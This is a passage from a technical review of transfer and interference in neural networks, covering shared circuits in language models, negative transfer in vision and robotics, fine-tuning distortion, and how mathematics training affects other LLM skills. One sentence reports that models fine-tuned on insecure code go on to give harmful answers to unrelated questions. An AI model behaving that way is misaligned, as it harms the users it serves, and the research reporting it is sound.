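In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) found much more sharing. They trained recurrent networks on 15 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it through a delay, and then responds in the same direction. MemoryAnti is the same except that the network responds in the opposite direction. All the tasks use the same stimulus inputs and outputs, and a separate rule input indicates the current task.

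Without noise, the activity h of the network's units changes according to:

τ dh/dt = −h + σ(W_rec h + W_in u + b)

Here u is the input, τ sets the speed of change, and σ is a smooth function that keeps each unit's drive positive. For a constant input, the network has fixed points, which are states where the activity stops changing (dh/dt = 0). Stable fixed points attract nearby activity, so they can store information. To remember a direction, the networks formed an approximate ring of fixed points, with a different place on the ring for each direction. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "dynamical motif" for a pattern of activity that performs a particular computation in this way.

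To test whether tasks A and B use the same motif, they gradually changed the input from one task's to the other's:

u(α) = (1 − α)u_A + αu_B

If the fixed points moved smoothly as α went from 0 to 1, without appearing or vanishing, they counted the motif as shared. Several memory tasks shared a ring by this test. A break in the path is weaker evidence that two motifs are separate, because another route between the inputs might be smooth. Silencing groups of units also had selective effects, and silencing one group affected only the tasks with a delayed response.

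The best evidence of reuse comes from learning a new task. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on the other 14 tasks, froze its weights, and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. In a network with 256 units, that input has 256 weights, compared with 65,536 recurrent weights. The network learned the task quickly. Pretraining on just two tasks, one that required memory and one that required reversing a direction, worked about as well. Without a reversal task in pretraining, learning was slow and unreliable, and the networks that succeeded formed a new reversal motif but reused the old memory motif. Reusing a motif this way is close to calling a subroutine, because the new input selects a computation that the fixed recurrent weights carry out.

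Networks almost ten times as large also shared motifs, so sharing was not just a way to save space. The method worked less well for tasks with an unusual computation, such as judging whether two stimuli matched. In The Transmitter's *Neural-network analysis posits how brains build skills*, Driscoll proposes that animals may reuse motifs too, so the order in which they learn tasks would affect how fast they learn.

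Similar activity alone would not have established this, because networks with different internal connections can produce the same activity. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) constructs two small linear networks that follow exactly the same path of activity from one starting point, but a disturbance to one variable spreads to the other in only one of the networks. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) finds a ring-like memory structure in another network trained on the same 15 tasks, but notes that its measure would need further task-by-task analysis to establish reuse.

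### Attention heads shared by two language tasks

In language models, researchers usually look for shared circuits. A circuit is a small set of components that accounts for one behaviour. Researchers often find circuits by patching, which copies a component's output from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the model's answer changes, the component matters for that behaviour.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits that GPT2-Medium uses for two tasks. In the name task, the prompt mentions Matthew and Robert, then says that Robert gave a ring to someone, and the model should continue with "Matthew". In the colour task, the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered for at least one task, 25 (78%) mattered for both.

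Both circuits detect a repeated word and use it to choose which earlier word to copy. In the name task, the repeated name is the wrong answer, and three inhibition heads steer the later copying heads away from it. In the colour task, the repeated word is the object in the question, and three different heads help the copying heads find its colour. The inhibition heads are still active, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help.

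GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. Merullo and colleagues then changed the inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the score of any word it attends to, so that they all attended to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The researchers had to know the correct answer to choose the wrong colours, so this figure does not measure what the model could do unaided. Changing the inhibition heads alone raised accuracy to 81.5%. When they made both changes, the copying heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts. The connection between the inhibition heads and the copying heads therefore works in both tasks.

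Two other tasks, choosing a later year and naming a capital city, shared only 17% to 25% of their components with the name and colour circuits. Merullo and colleagues had picked the colour task because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task. In larger models, the name and colour tasks shared fewer of their ten most important heads, with five in GPT2-Large and none in GPT2-XL. Some heads in GPT2-XL still had the same function in both tasks, so a count of shared heads can miss similarities in how a model solves them.

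### Shared function or generic machinery

Two tasks may depend on the same component because they need the same function, or because every task needs that component. For example, a layer that turns tokens into useful vectors would belong to almost any circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, argue that earlier work on overlap did not separate these two explanations. They compared circuits in five models with roughly two to four billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the name task, copying colours, and two sets of science questions.

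Let Δ(A,B) be the drop in accuracy on task A after removing the circuit for task B. Li and Subramani define:

specificity gap = Δ(A,A) − the average of Δ(A,B) over the other tasks B

A gap near zero means that removing a task's own circuit does no more damage than removing another task's. They measured it for circuits made of whole components (attention heads and MLP layers) and for circuits made of individual MLP neurons, using two methods of finding circuits:

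| Parts of the circuit | Gap with EAP-IG | Gap with RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

The circuits made of whole components were barely specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in all six circuits. Of these, 14 were MLP layers, which make up only about 4% of the model's components. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two tasks can count as sharing a layer even if they use different neurons inside it.

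The neuron circuits were more specific but less consistent. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. The result also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani measured overlap as the number of shared components divided by the total number of distinct components in the two circuits. By this measure, the circuits for Merullo and colleagues' two tasks overlap by 0.78. The two search methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while circuits for different tasks found with EAP-IG alone overlapped by 0.56.

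This is a serious objection to treating overlap as evidence of a shared function, because a component that every task depends on is different from a subroutine that two tasks use for a particular purpose. The objection is less damaging to Merullo and colleagues' result, because they counted only attention heads in the two main circuits, found less overlap with other tasks, and tested how the heads affect one another. Li and Subramani also suggest that widely shared components may help models generalise. If so, fine-tuning those components for one narrow task could affect many others.

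### Interventions that test for a shared function

A first requirement is to choose the components using one task and test the same components on the other. If researchers search again for the second task, they learn only that it has a circuit too. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, met this requirement using the model Pythia-410M. They varied the numbers of two meaningless symbols in a prompt and selected eight attention heads that carried the effect on the model's preference between "yes" and "no". They then removed those heads while the model judged from 16 short reports whether one state of affairs had more support than another. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers.

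Removing a component can also disrupt a task without showing what the component does for it. A better test is to insert an intermediate result from one task into another and predict the network's exact answer. Generic machinery is unlikely to pass this test, because the inserted result has to mean the same thing in both tasks.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, even though it represents months as points on a circle and could have rotated six steps around it. It uses the same addition step for numbers, weekdays and hours.

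Feucht and colleagues first searched for a small set of directions in the model's internal vectors that held the sum. If R is a matrix whose columns are those directions, they replaced the vector h of one prompt with:

h + R(Rᵀh* − Rᵀh)

where h* is the vector from another prompt. This changes the part of h that holds the sum and leaves the rest alone. When they inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", and its accuracy was close to its normal accuracy on months. In the other direction, inserting the result of "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem tended to produce 14. Transfers from months to addition produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

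These transfers also showed where some of the model's errors arose. When the model gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, its internal result was often the correct sum, 30. Across the questions about months that it answered incorrectly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of the transfers. In those cases, the shared addition worked but the conversion back to a month failed.

The model stores the sum s as angles 2πs/T, for periods T such as 2, 5 and 10. A period of 2 distinguishes odd from even, and a period of 10 gives the last digit. A direct calculation with months would probably use a period of 12. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that write the angles for s, about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP layer. The table shows the effect of removing these 28 neurons, and of removing all the others in the layer instead. For the three cyclic tasks, the number added is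 at most one full cycle.

| Task | Intact model | Without the 28 neurons | With only the 28 neurons in that MLP layer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

This is the strongest evidence here that a language model reuses a subroutine. One part of the network prepares the numbers, the shared neurons add them, and later layers convert the sum into the kind of answer the task requires. The weekday results are less clear, because the model seems to number the days with an unexplained shift of four. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that require addition.

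Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a countdown module in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. When the model writes a sentence of a set length, three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the target. One is most active early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third near the end. Their combined output grows as the end approaches.

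The model can also infer a target length that the prompt does not state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. When they replaced the internal vectors at the end of the first two strings with vectors from a prompt with shorter strings, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. The model represented stated sentence lengths, random string lengths and DNA sequence lengths in similar ways. When the researchers matched lengths across these tasks by the similarity of their representations, the relationship was nearly linear, with r² between 0.93 and 0.97.

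They searched ordinary text for strong activity in the three heads and found further uses, including predicting the end of a tweet quoted in a news article and laying out tables made of text characters. The geometry also matches that of a line-wrapping circuit found earlier in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so two separately trained models seem to have learned similar solutions. The experiment with strings moved a length between prompts of the same kind, so the evidence linking different tasks rests more on similar representations. This is less direct evidence of one shared function than Feucht and colleagues' transfers between addition and months.

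### Does more overlap mean better generalisation?

If a model reuses one circuit for different versions of a problem, it should generalise better between them. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this on 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. For each model and format, they identified the 1% of MLP neurons that most influenced its answers, right or wrong.

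| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits | Correlation between overlap and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | 0.75 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | 0.47 (not significant) |

Two random sets of 1% of the neurons would overlap by about 0.005, so even the Italian circuit shares far more neurons than expected by chance. But an overlap of 0.145 means only about a quarter of the neurons in the digit circuit are also in the English one. The correlations are across models, so they might arise because better-trained models have both more overlap and higher accuracy.

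Comparing problems within one model avoids this difficulty. In English, 12 of the 13 models relied significantly more on the digit circuit for problems they solved than for problems they got wrong, as did 11 models in Spanish and nine in Italian. When a model hardly used the circuit, it almost always failed, but using the circuit did not guarantee a correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's uncertainty about the next token predicted accuracy about as well as circuit use did in English, and much better in Spanish. De Varda and colleagues point out that finding shared neurons does not establish which algorithm the model uses.

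### Why some networks share and others do not

The evidence of reuse seems to conflict with the double-addition result, in which networks did not share a function even when both tasks required the same one. Inputs and outputs may explain the difference. In double addition, the two pairs of numbers have separate input and output units, with separate weights. A language model receives every task as tokens from one vocabulary, applies the same weights at every position, and produces its answer through one output matrix. Driscoll and colleagues' tasks also use common inputs and outputs. If sharing follows common inputs and outputs, as Csordás and colleagues concluded, language models and Driscoll and colleagues' networks should share more than the double-addition networks did. This explanation is an inference from separate experiments, which also differ in architecture, size and training.

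The partial overlap between digits and number words fits this explanation, because the function is the same but the tokens differ. The month results show that the tokens do not have to match, since earlier layers convert both "August" and "8" into a format that the same neurons can add. Attention may make this easier by moving information to where those neurons can use it, and Csordás and colleagues raise the possibility that it reduces the routing problem. It does not always do so, since the transformer they tested on verbal commands also used separate weights for particular combinations.

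Spare capacity may also affect whether tasks share modules. The network that classified scrambled digits shared later weights only when it ran out of free ones, and the name and colour tasks overlapped less in larger versions of GPT-2. But Driscoll and colleagues' larger networks still shared motifs, so spare capacity does not always lead to separate copies. One could test more directly whether common tokens lead to a common adder by training two identical transformers to add in two settings. One transformer would use the same digit tokens in both settings, and the other would use a different set in each. Deleting the weights each transformer needs to add in one setting, then testing it in the other, would show whether it uses the same adder for both.

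## Comparisons in which transfer makes the target task worse

Sharing a computation between tasks helps only if both tasks need it. If they don't, transfer can reduce performance on the target task, which is called negative transfer. Many transfer studies can't detect this because they don't include a comparison with training on the target task alone.

In *To Transfer or Not To Transfer*, Rosenstein, Marx and colleagues (2005) made the comparison with a simple statistical classifier that predicts whether a person will accept a meeting invitation. Twenty-one people supplied between 99 and 400 examples each. The researchers trained the classifier on 2 to 32 examples from one person, then added all the examples from someone else. They gave the classifier separate parameters for the two people and initially assumed that corresponding parameters were similar, but let their values diverge if the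 data contradicted this.

Adding examples from another person raised accuracy when the two people were similar and lowered it when they were dissimilar. Both effects shrank as the number of target examples increased. Using separate parameters for each person almost always did at least as well as merging their data, but many pairs still showed negative transfer. A dissimilar source does the most harm when there are only a few target examples, and there is then little evidence to identify it as dissimilar.

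Wang and colleagues controlled the mismatch directly, using photographs of 31 kinds of object. The source images came from Amazon and the target images from a digital camera. With probability ε, they distorted a source image, for example by rotating it or adding noise. Independently, and with the same probability, they gave it a random label. They then trained DANN, a network that learns to classify both sets using features that do not reveal which set an image came from. The table gives the transfer gain in percentage points:

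| Share of target training images with labels | ε = 0 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.7 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +73.7 | +37.3 | +17.2 | +9.7 |
| 10% | +28.4 | +4.4 | −1.2 | −18.4 |
| 30% | +1.5 | −6.5 | −8.9 | −28.4 |
| 50% | −4.6 | −12.1 | −18.8 | −23.2 |

Even a badly corrupted source helps when there are no target labels, because the baseline then performs at chance, but even the unaltered Amazon photographs hurt when half the target images are labelled. In Rosenstein and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the harm faded as target data increased. This is probably because their classifier could rely less on the source as it received more target data, whereas DANN's training objective gives the source the same weight however many target labels there are.

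Wrong labels seem to do more harm than distorted images. In a test with two very similar sets of photographs, Wang and colleagues distorted every source image but kept the labels correct. When 30% of the target images were labeled, the distorted source still improved DANN's accuracy by 6.5 points.

To reduce the harm, the researchers trained a second network to estimate D, the probability that an image and its label come from the target set. Each source example gets the weight D/(1 − D), so an example with D = 0.2 counts a quarter as much as one with D = 0.5. With 30% of the target labels and ε = 0.9, weighting raised accuracy from 51.3% to 80.6% and changed the transfer gain from −28.4 points to +0.9. Weighting worked less well with few labels. With 10% of the labels and ε = 0.3, it gave 60.7% accuracy, compared with 85.4% when they excluded the altered images.

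### Harmful source classes

Nobody marks the harmful examples in a real source dataset. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, looked for them in ImageNet, one class at a time. Removing a single class and retraining would show little, because ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog and the others would make up for a missing one. They instead trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the 1,000 classes, and transferred every network to the target task. The influence of source class C on target image t is then:

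influence = (average of f(t) over networks trained with C) − (average of f(t) over networks trained without C)

Here f(t) is the probability that the transferred network assigns to the correct label of t. For CIFAR-10, the most helpful classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", and the harmful ones included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle".

Jain and colleagues removed the most harmful classes, trained new source networks, and retrained only the last layer on each target. They also tried keeping only the ImageNet classes that a dictionary of word meanings links to the target's classes. The table shows target accuracy for five of their 11 datasets:

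| Target | All of ImageNet | Harmful classes removed | Only related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Car models | 39.6% | 40.6% | 21.7% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | – |

Removing some ImageNet classes improved results on ten of the 11 targets, five of them by less than a point. These are the best results over different numbers of removed classes, so they slightly overstate the gains. Keeping only related classes usually did much worse than using all of ImageNet, so models learn useful features from many classes that look irrelevant.

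A source class can also help with some target images and hurt with others. "Sorrel horse" was one of the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10 overall, yet it led the network to mistake a particular dog for a horse. These effects are hard to estimate for single images. Jain and colleagues checked 112 images that their estimates had linked to particular source classes. Removing the linked class made the network correct more often on 53% of the images and less often on 34%.

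The baseline in these experiments is a network trained on all of ImageNet, so the results show that part of a source dataset can be harmful, not that ImageNet as a whole causes negative transfer. The method also takes a lot of computing time, about half an hour on one graphics processor for each source network and roughly 3,770 hours for all of them. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) calls it prohibitively slow and proposes a way to prune source data with less computation.

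### Good features damaged by fine-tuning

Even a well-chosen source can lose some of its value during fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, traced one cause to the random output layer that standard practice places on top of pretrained features. They analysed a network f(x) = v·Bx, where B computes the features and v is the output layer. For a training example x with correct answer y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is:

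2(v·Bx − y) v xᵀ

As with Salman and colleagues' yellow square, the updates don't change the features in directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. Here, however, the unchanged features are good, and the errors arise because v adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pretrained feature is h = x₁ + x₂. The output weight v starts at zero, and x₂ is zero in every training example. If only v trains, it reaches 1, and the network is right for all inputs. If the feature trains too, training with small gradient steps ends at v ≈ 0.79 and h ≈ 1.27x₁ + x₂. The network then predicts x₁ + 0.79x₂, which fits the training data but is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

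If fine-tuning had started from v = 1, there would have been no error to correct and the feature would not have changed. This suggests a simple remedy, which is to train the output layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tested it on real images. The table gives average accuracy over six test sets like the training data and ten from shifted distributions:

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
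|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

One network was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning gave 55.5% accuracy, training only the output layer gave 79.7%, and the two-step method gave 80.7%. Most of the average advantage of training only the output layer comes from this test and two difficult variants of ImageNet.

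As the theory predicts, the damage from full fine-tuning depends on the pretrained features being good and the shift being large. Full fine-tuning did better than training only the output layer when the new images closely resembled the training set (92.3% against 82.7%), and also on shifted data when the pretrained features were weaker (71% against 66%).

Direct evidence for the mechanism is less clear. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, probably because real shifted images still have a lot in common with the training images. Training the output layer first reduced both distances by a factor of nearly 20.

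Full fine-tuning still beat training from scratch, so this was not negative transfer. It reduced a positive transfer gain on shifted data.

Longer pretraining can make a model easier to damage through later changes to its weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) gave the same instruction tuning to copies of OLMo-1B from different points in pretraining. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before tuning. In much smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights also did more damage after longer pretraining.

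The comparison is with an earlier copy of the model, so it shows harm from additional source training, not from pretraining as a whole. Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In Friedemann and colleagues' molecular models, however, long training on brackets made performance worse than training from scratch.

### Interference in people and networks

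Psychologists call it interference when learning a second task causes forgetting of the first. In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues gave 305 people and matching two-layer networks the same pair of tasks.

In task A, learners had to place six plants on a circle, once for summer and once for winter. A fixed rule linked the two positions, such as "winter is 120° clockwise from summer". Task B used six new plants. One group kept the old rule, another had it shifted by 30°, and a third had it shifted by 180°. Everyone then returned to task A.

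Both people and networks found the start of task B easier when its rule was similar to task A's (a 30° shift). But when the networks with the 30° shift returned to task A, they applied the new rule to the old plants, whereas those with the 180° shift went back to the correct rule. In the hidden layers of the 30° networks, both tasks used the same two-dimensional space of activity, so learning task B overwrote the rule for task A. The 180° networks formed a second space at right angles to the first, which took longer to learn but left the old rule intact.

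People showed the same pattern on average, but participants given the 30° shift fell into two groups. Holton and colleagues call the 47.5% who used the new rule when they returned to task A "lumpers", and the others "splitters". When participants switched to task B, winter accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for lumpers and 21 for splitters. Lumpers also did better on a plant whose winter position they had never been shown (81% against 69%), while splitters remembered individual summer positions better (67% against 60%). Networks with small starting weights behaved more like lumpers, and those with large starting weights behaved more like splitters.

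These drops in accuracy do not count as negative transfer, because they are measured from the end of task A to the start of task B. No group learned task B alone, so the experiment cannot show whether learning task A first made anyone worse at task B.

*The effects of task similarity during representation learning* reports that networks trained on two tasks learned faster when the tasks had identical dimensions and the same structure. Tasks with similar but not identical dimensions interfered with each other.

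### Negative transfer without forgetting

In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) measured negative transfer separately from forgetting in simulated robot tasks. They chose 24 tasks that a network could learn almost perfectly from scratch, then trained networks on one task and fine-tuned them on another. The 780 runs covered 39 pairs of tasks and two reinforcement learning algorithms. Negative transfer was common, though its size depended on the tasks, their order and the algorithm. In one sequence, a network that had learned to sweep an object into a hole completely failed to learn to push an object past a wall.

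They also tested longer sequences, which they had selected for having little negative transfer ("easy") or a lot ("hard"). The table gives results for one algorithm, SAC, in percentage points of success rate:

| Method | Transfer gain, easy | Transfer gain, hard | Forgetting, easy | Forgetting, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −9.6 | −50.0 | 90.0 | 50.4 |
| ClonEx | −5.7 | −51.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
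| Reset & Distill | −0.2 | −4.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

ClonEx trains the network to keep imitating its recorded actions on earlier tasks. This almost eliminated forgetting but did not reduce negative transfer in the hard sequence. Reset & Distill learns each task in a network with new random weights, then trains a second network to imitate the first. Because this gives up transfer to new tasks, it removes nearly all the harm but also cannot gain much from a useful source.

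Ahn and colleagues also gave the newly reset network access to features from the network that stored the earlier tasks, much as a progressive network does. The reset network again struggled to learn the pushing task with this connection, but learned it without the connection. Old features can therefore interfere with learning even when the new network does not start from the old weights. This agrees with Rusu and colleagues' suggestion that old features can lead a new network to a mediocre strategy, though the evidence comes from one sequence of three tasks.

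### Recent results from robots and foundation models

Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained one network to walk with 16 simulated robots and compared it with separate networks for each robot. All of them learned from recorded movements and rewards. In one dataset the recordings came from expert walkers, and in another 70% came from early, clumsy stages of training. The table gives the reward for walking forward:

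| Robot | Expert data, alone | Expert data, joint | Mostly poor data, alone | Mostly poor data, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 53.5 | 53.5 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.1 | 53.4 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

On poor data, the average changed little, but one robot improved greatly and two others failed almost completely. Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to conflicting gradients, where an update that helps one robot undoes progress on another. When they grouped robots by body shape and updated the network for one group at a time, performance improved by up to 39.8%, which supports this explanation. But a robot's average gradient similarity to the others poorly predicts whether its performance drops. H1's similarity was exactly average, while the four-legged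 ANYmal B had the lowest of all and lost only 0.2 points.

How the data are combined may also matter. In a separate experiment, G1 learned faster when Abe and colleagues first trained the network on the other 15 robots and then fine-tuned it on G1 alone.

Mismatched interfaces may also cause harm. Xie, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Unify Robot Actions in Camera Frame*, note that robot datasets often record positions relative to each robot's own base, so the same numbers can mean different movements. They converted about 97,000 recordings from four robot platforms into positions relative to the camera. Pretraining on this common format gave better results than the alternatives they tested.

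Joint training sometimes has little effect. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports success rates on the Bridge benchmark of about 63% for training on several robots and 62.8% for training on one. On Robocasa, the rates are 52–53% for several robots and 53.4% for one.

*ATLAS* (2025) measured how training a language model on one language affects its performance on another, for up to 38 languages. Languages from the same family or with the same script helped each other more, but low-resource languages such as Urdu and Pashto showed negative transfer with every other language considered.

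*How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) tested five pretrained encoders on recognising infants' pain across datasets and found significant negative transfer in 18 of 30 combinations of encoder, source and target. Full fine-tuning was also unstable, with F1 scores of 0.70, 0.27 and 0.38 in three runs on the same data. The paper links this instability to feature distortion, but it is not specific evidence of distortion, because Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts a particular loss on shifted data.

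Some recent papers use "negative transfer" more loosely. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026), on language models with fewer than a billion parameters, applies the term to any drop on the target task or general benchmarks after fine-tuning. A drop on general benchmarks is forgetting. A drop on the target task shows that fine-tuning did harm, but not that pretraining did, because the models before and after fine-tuning share the same pretraining.

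### Telling the causes apart

A negative transfer gain could come from the wrong source data, the wrong layers, or damage during fine-tuning. To find out which, a researcher can start from the harmful transfer and change one thing at a time, with the same target data and the same test set. Each change also needs a control, because it alters something else as well:

| Change | Cause if performance recovers | Control |
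|---|---|---|
| Remove suspect source examples | wrong source data | remove the same number at random |
| Copy different layers | wrong layers | copy the same layers from a network trained on the target |
| Train the output layer before the rest | damage during fine-tuning | match the total training |

Jain and colleagues included the first control because removing data also makes the source dataset smaller. The second control is Yosinski and colleagues' BnB network, which shows how much of a loss comes from separating layers that had adapted to each other. Copying different layers is worth trying because, in Shinnick and colleagues' sorting results, copying only the source network's attention layers helped even though copying the whole network hurt.

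More than one change may improve the result. For example, if corrupted source labels damage mainly the upper layers, either correcting the labels or copying fewer layers would help. Testing both changes together would show whether they fix the same problem. If they do, the combined improvement should be little larger than the better change achieves alone.

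## Language models trained on one narrow task, and what changes on others

Engineers who fine-tune a language model usually start from all of its layers, so they don't have to choose which ones to copy. The new training data may cover a single task, but the model uses the same weights for every other task, so training on one can affect the others. Some researchers train models on mathematics and test whether they also improve at programming, science or conversation. Others train models on one kind of bad answer, such as code with security flaws, and find that the models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Both effects could arise if training strengthens something abstract that many tasks use.

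### Mathematics training and other tasks

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models tuned for reasoning. Some were trained with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Others were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for correct final answers.

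All nine supervised models in the detailed results got worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a passage, although eight improved at reasoning outside mathematics. All six reinforcement-trained models improved at reasoning outside mathematics, and five also improved at the tasks that need little reasoning. But seven of the supervised models started from models already trained to follow instructions, while all the reinforcement-trained models started from base models, which had less instruction-following ability to lose.

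Huan and colleagues therefore trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised training, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and they kept only those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution's score was:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of the 16 solutions are correct, each correct one scores +1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes high-scoring solutions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, so the model learns only from text it already had some chance of writing.

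Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with the same collection of problems. Each cell gives Huan and colleagues' score, then Cheng and colleagues', in per cent:

| Test | Before training | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 / 14.3 | 52.0 / 63.0 | 55.7 / 33.1 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 / 29.4 | 21.9 / 18.8 | 40.6 / 35.3 |
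| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 / 42.4 | 55.9 / 56.1 | 57.7 / 47.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 / 54.3 | 68.6 / 61.8 | 65.4 / 66.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 / 11.8 | 1.7 / 1.6 | 28.2 / 53.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 / 66.2 | 42.3 / 22.0 | 70.0 / 59.6 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 / 35.8 | 2.3 / 0.0 | 40.7 / 29.1 |

Both studies found that supervised training improved performance on science but worsened it on programming and instruction following. This decline is better described as forgetting than as negative transfer, the term Huan and colleagues use, because the base model could already do these tasks.

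Some of these changes probably have little to do with ability. A model guessing whether statements were false would often be right, so a score of 0% suggests its answers were not in the required format. On the planning test, one base model scored 10.7% in one study and 54.3% in the other, so much of the 58-point gain from supervised training in the first study may also come from learning to answer in the required format.

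Reinforcement learning did not always transfer well either. Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model already tuned to follow instructions. On 14 tests outside mathematics, reinforcement learning improved Qwen on eight and Gemma on four. Supervised training improved Qwen on four and Gemma on none. Cheng and colleagues think the demonstrations suited Qwen better than Gemma because they came from a Qwen model.

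### Internal changes after mathematics training

Huan and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model from its starting point. They averaged the model's internal vectors along their two main directions of variation and measured how far this average moved during training. On mathematics, it moved 19.2 units with supervised training and 8.5 with reinforcement learning. On the non-reasoning tasks, where the scores differed most, the distances were almost the same, at 38.2 and 36.9.

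The measure does not predict transfer well in other models. One model trained with reinforcement learning moved 64.8 units on the non-reasoning tasks and improved at them, while the supervised model S1.1-32B moved only 7.5 units and got worse at them.

The models' outputs differed more clearly. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over possible next tokens. On instruction following, the divergence from the base model was 0.283 for one supervised model and 0.019 for the reinforcement-trained one. When asked to write a resignation email, a supervised model changed the ranking of 158 tokens, compared with 14 for the reinforcement-trained model. Many of the 158 were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are typical of long attempts at mathematics problems. Longer responses contain more tokens that can change, but these words suggest that the model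 carried a habit from mathematics into a task that did not need it.

Cheng and colleagues instead compared the strategies models used before and after reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions at both stages and had a language model extract the strategy behind each answer. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the answers after training used a strategy missing from the base model's 16 answers to the same question, but 16 samples are too few to show that the base model could not have used it.

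They model this as a choice of strategy z followed by an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

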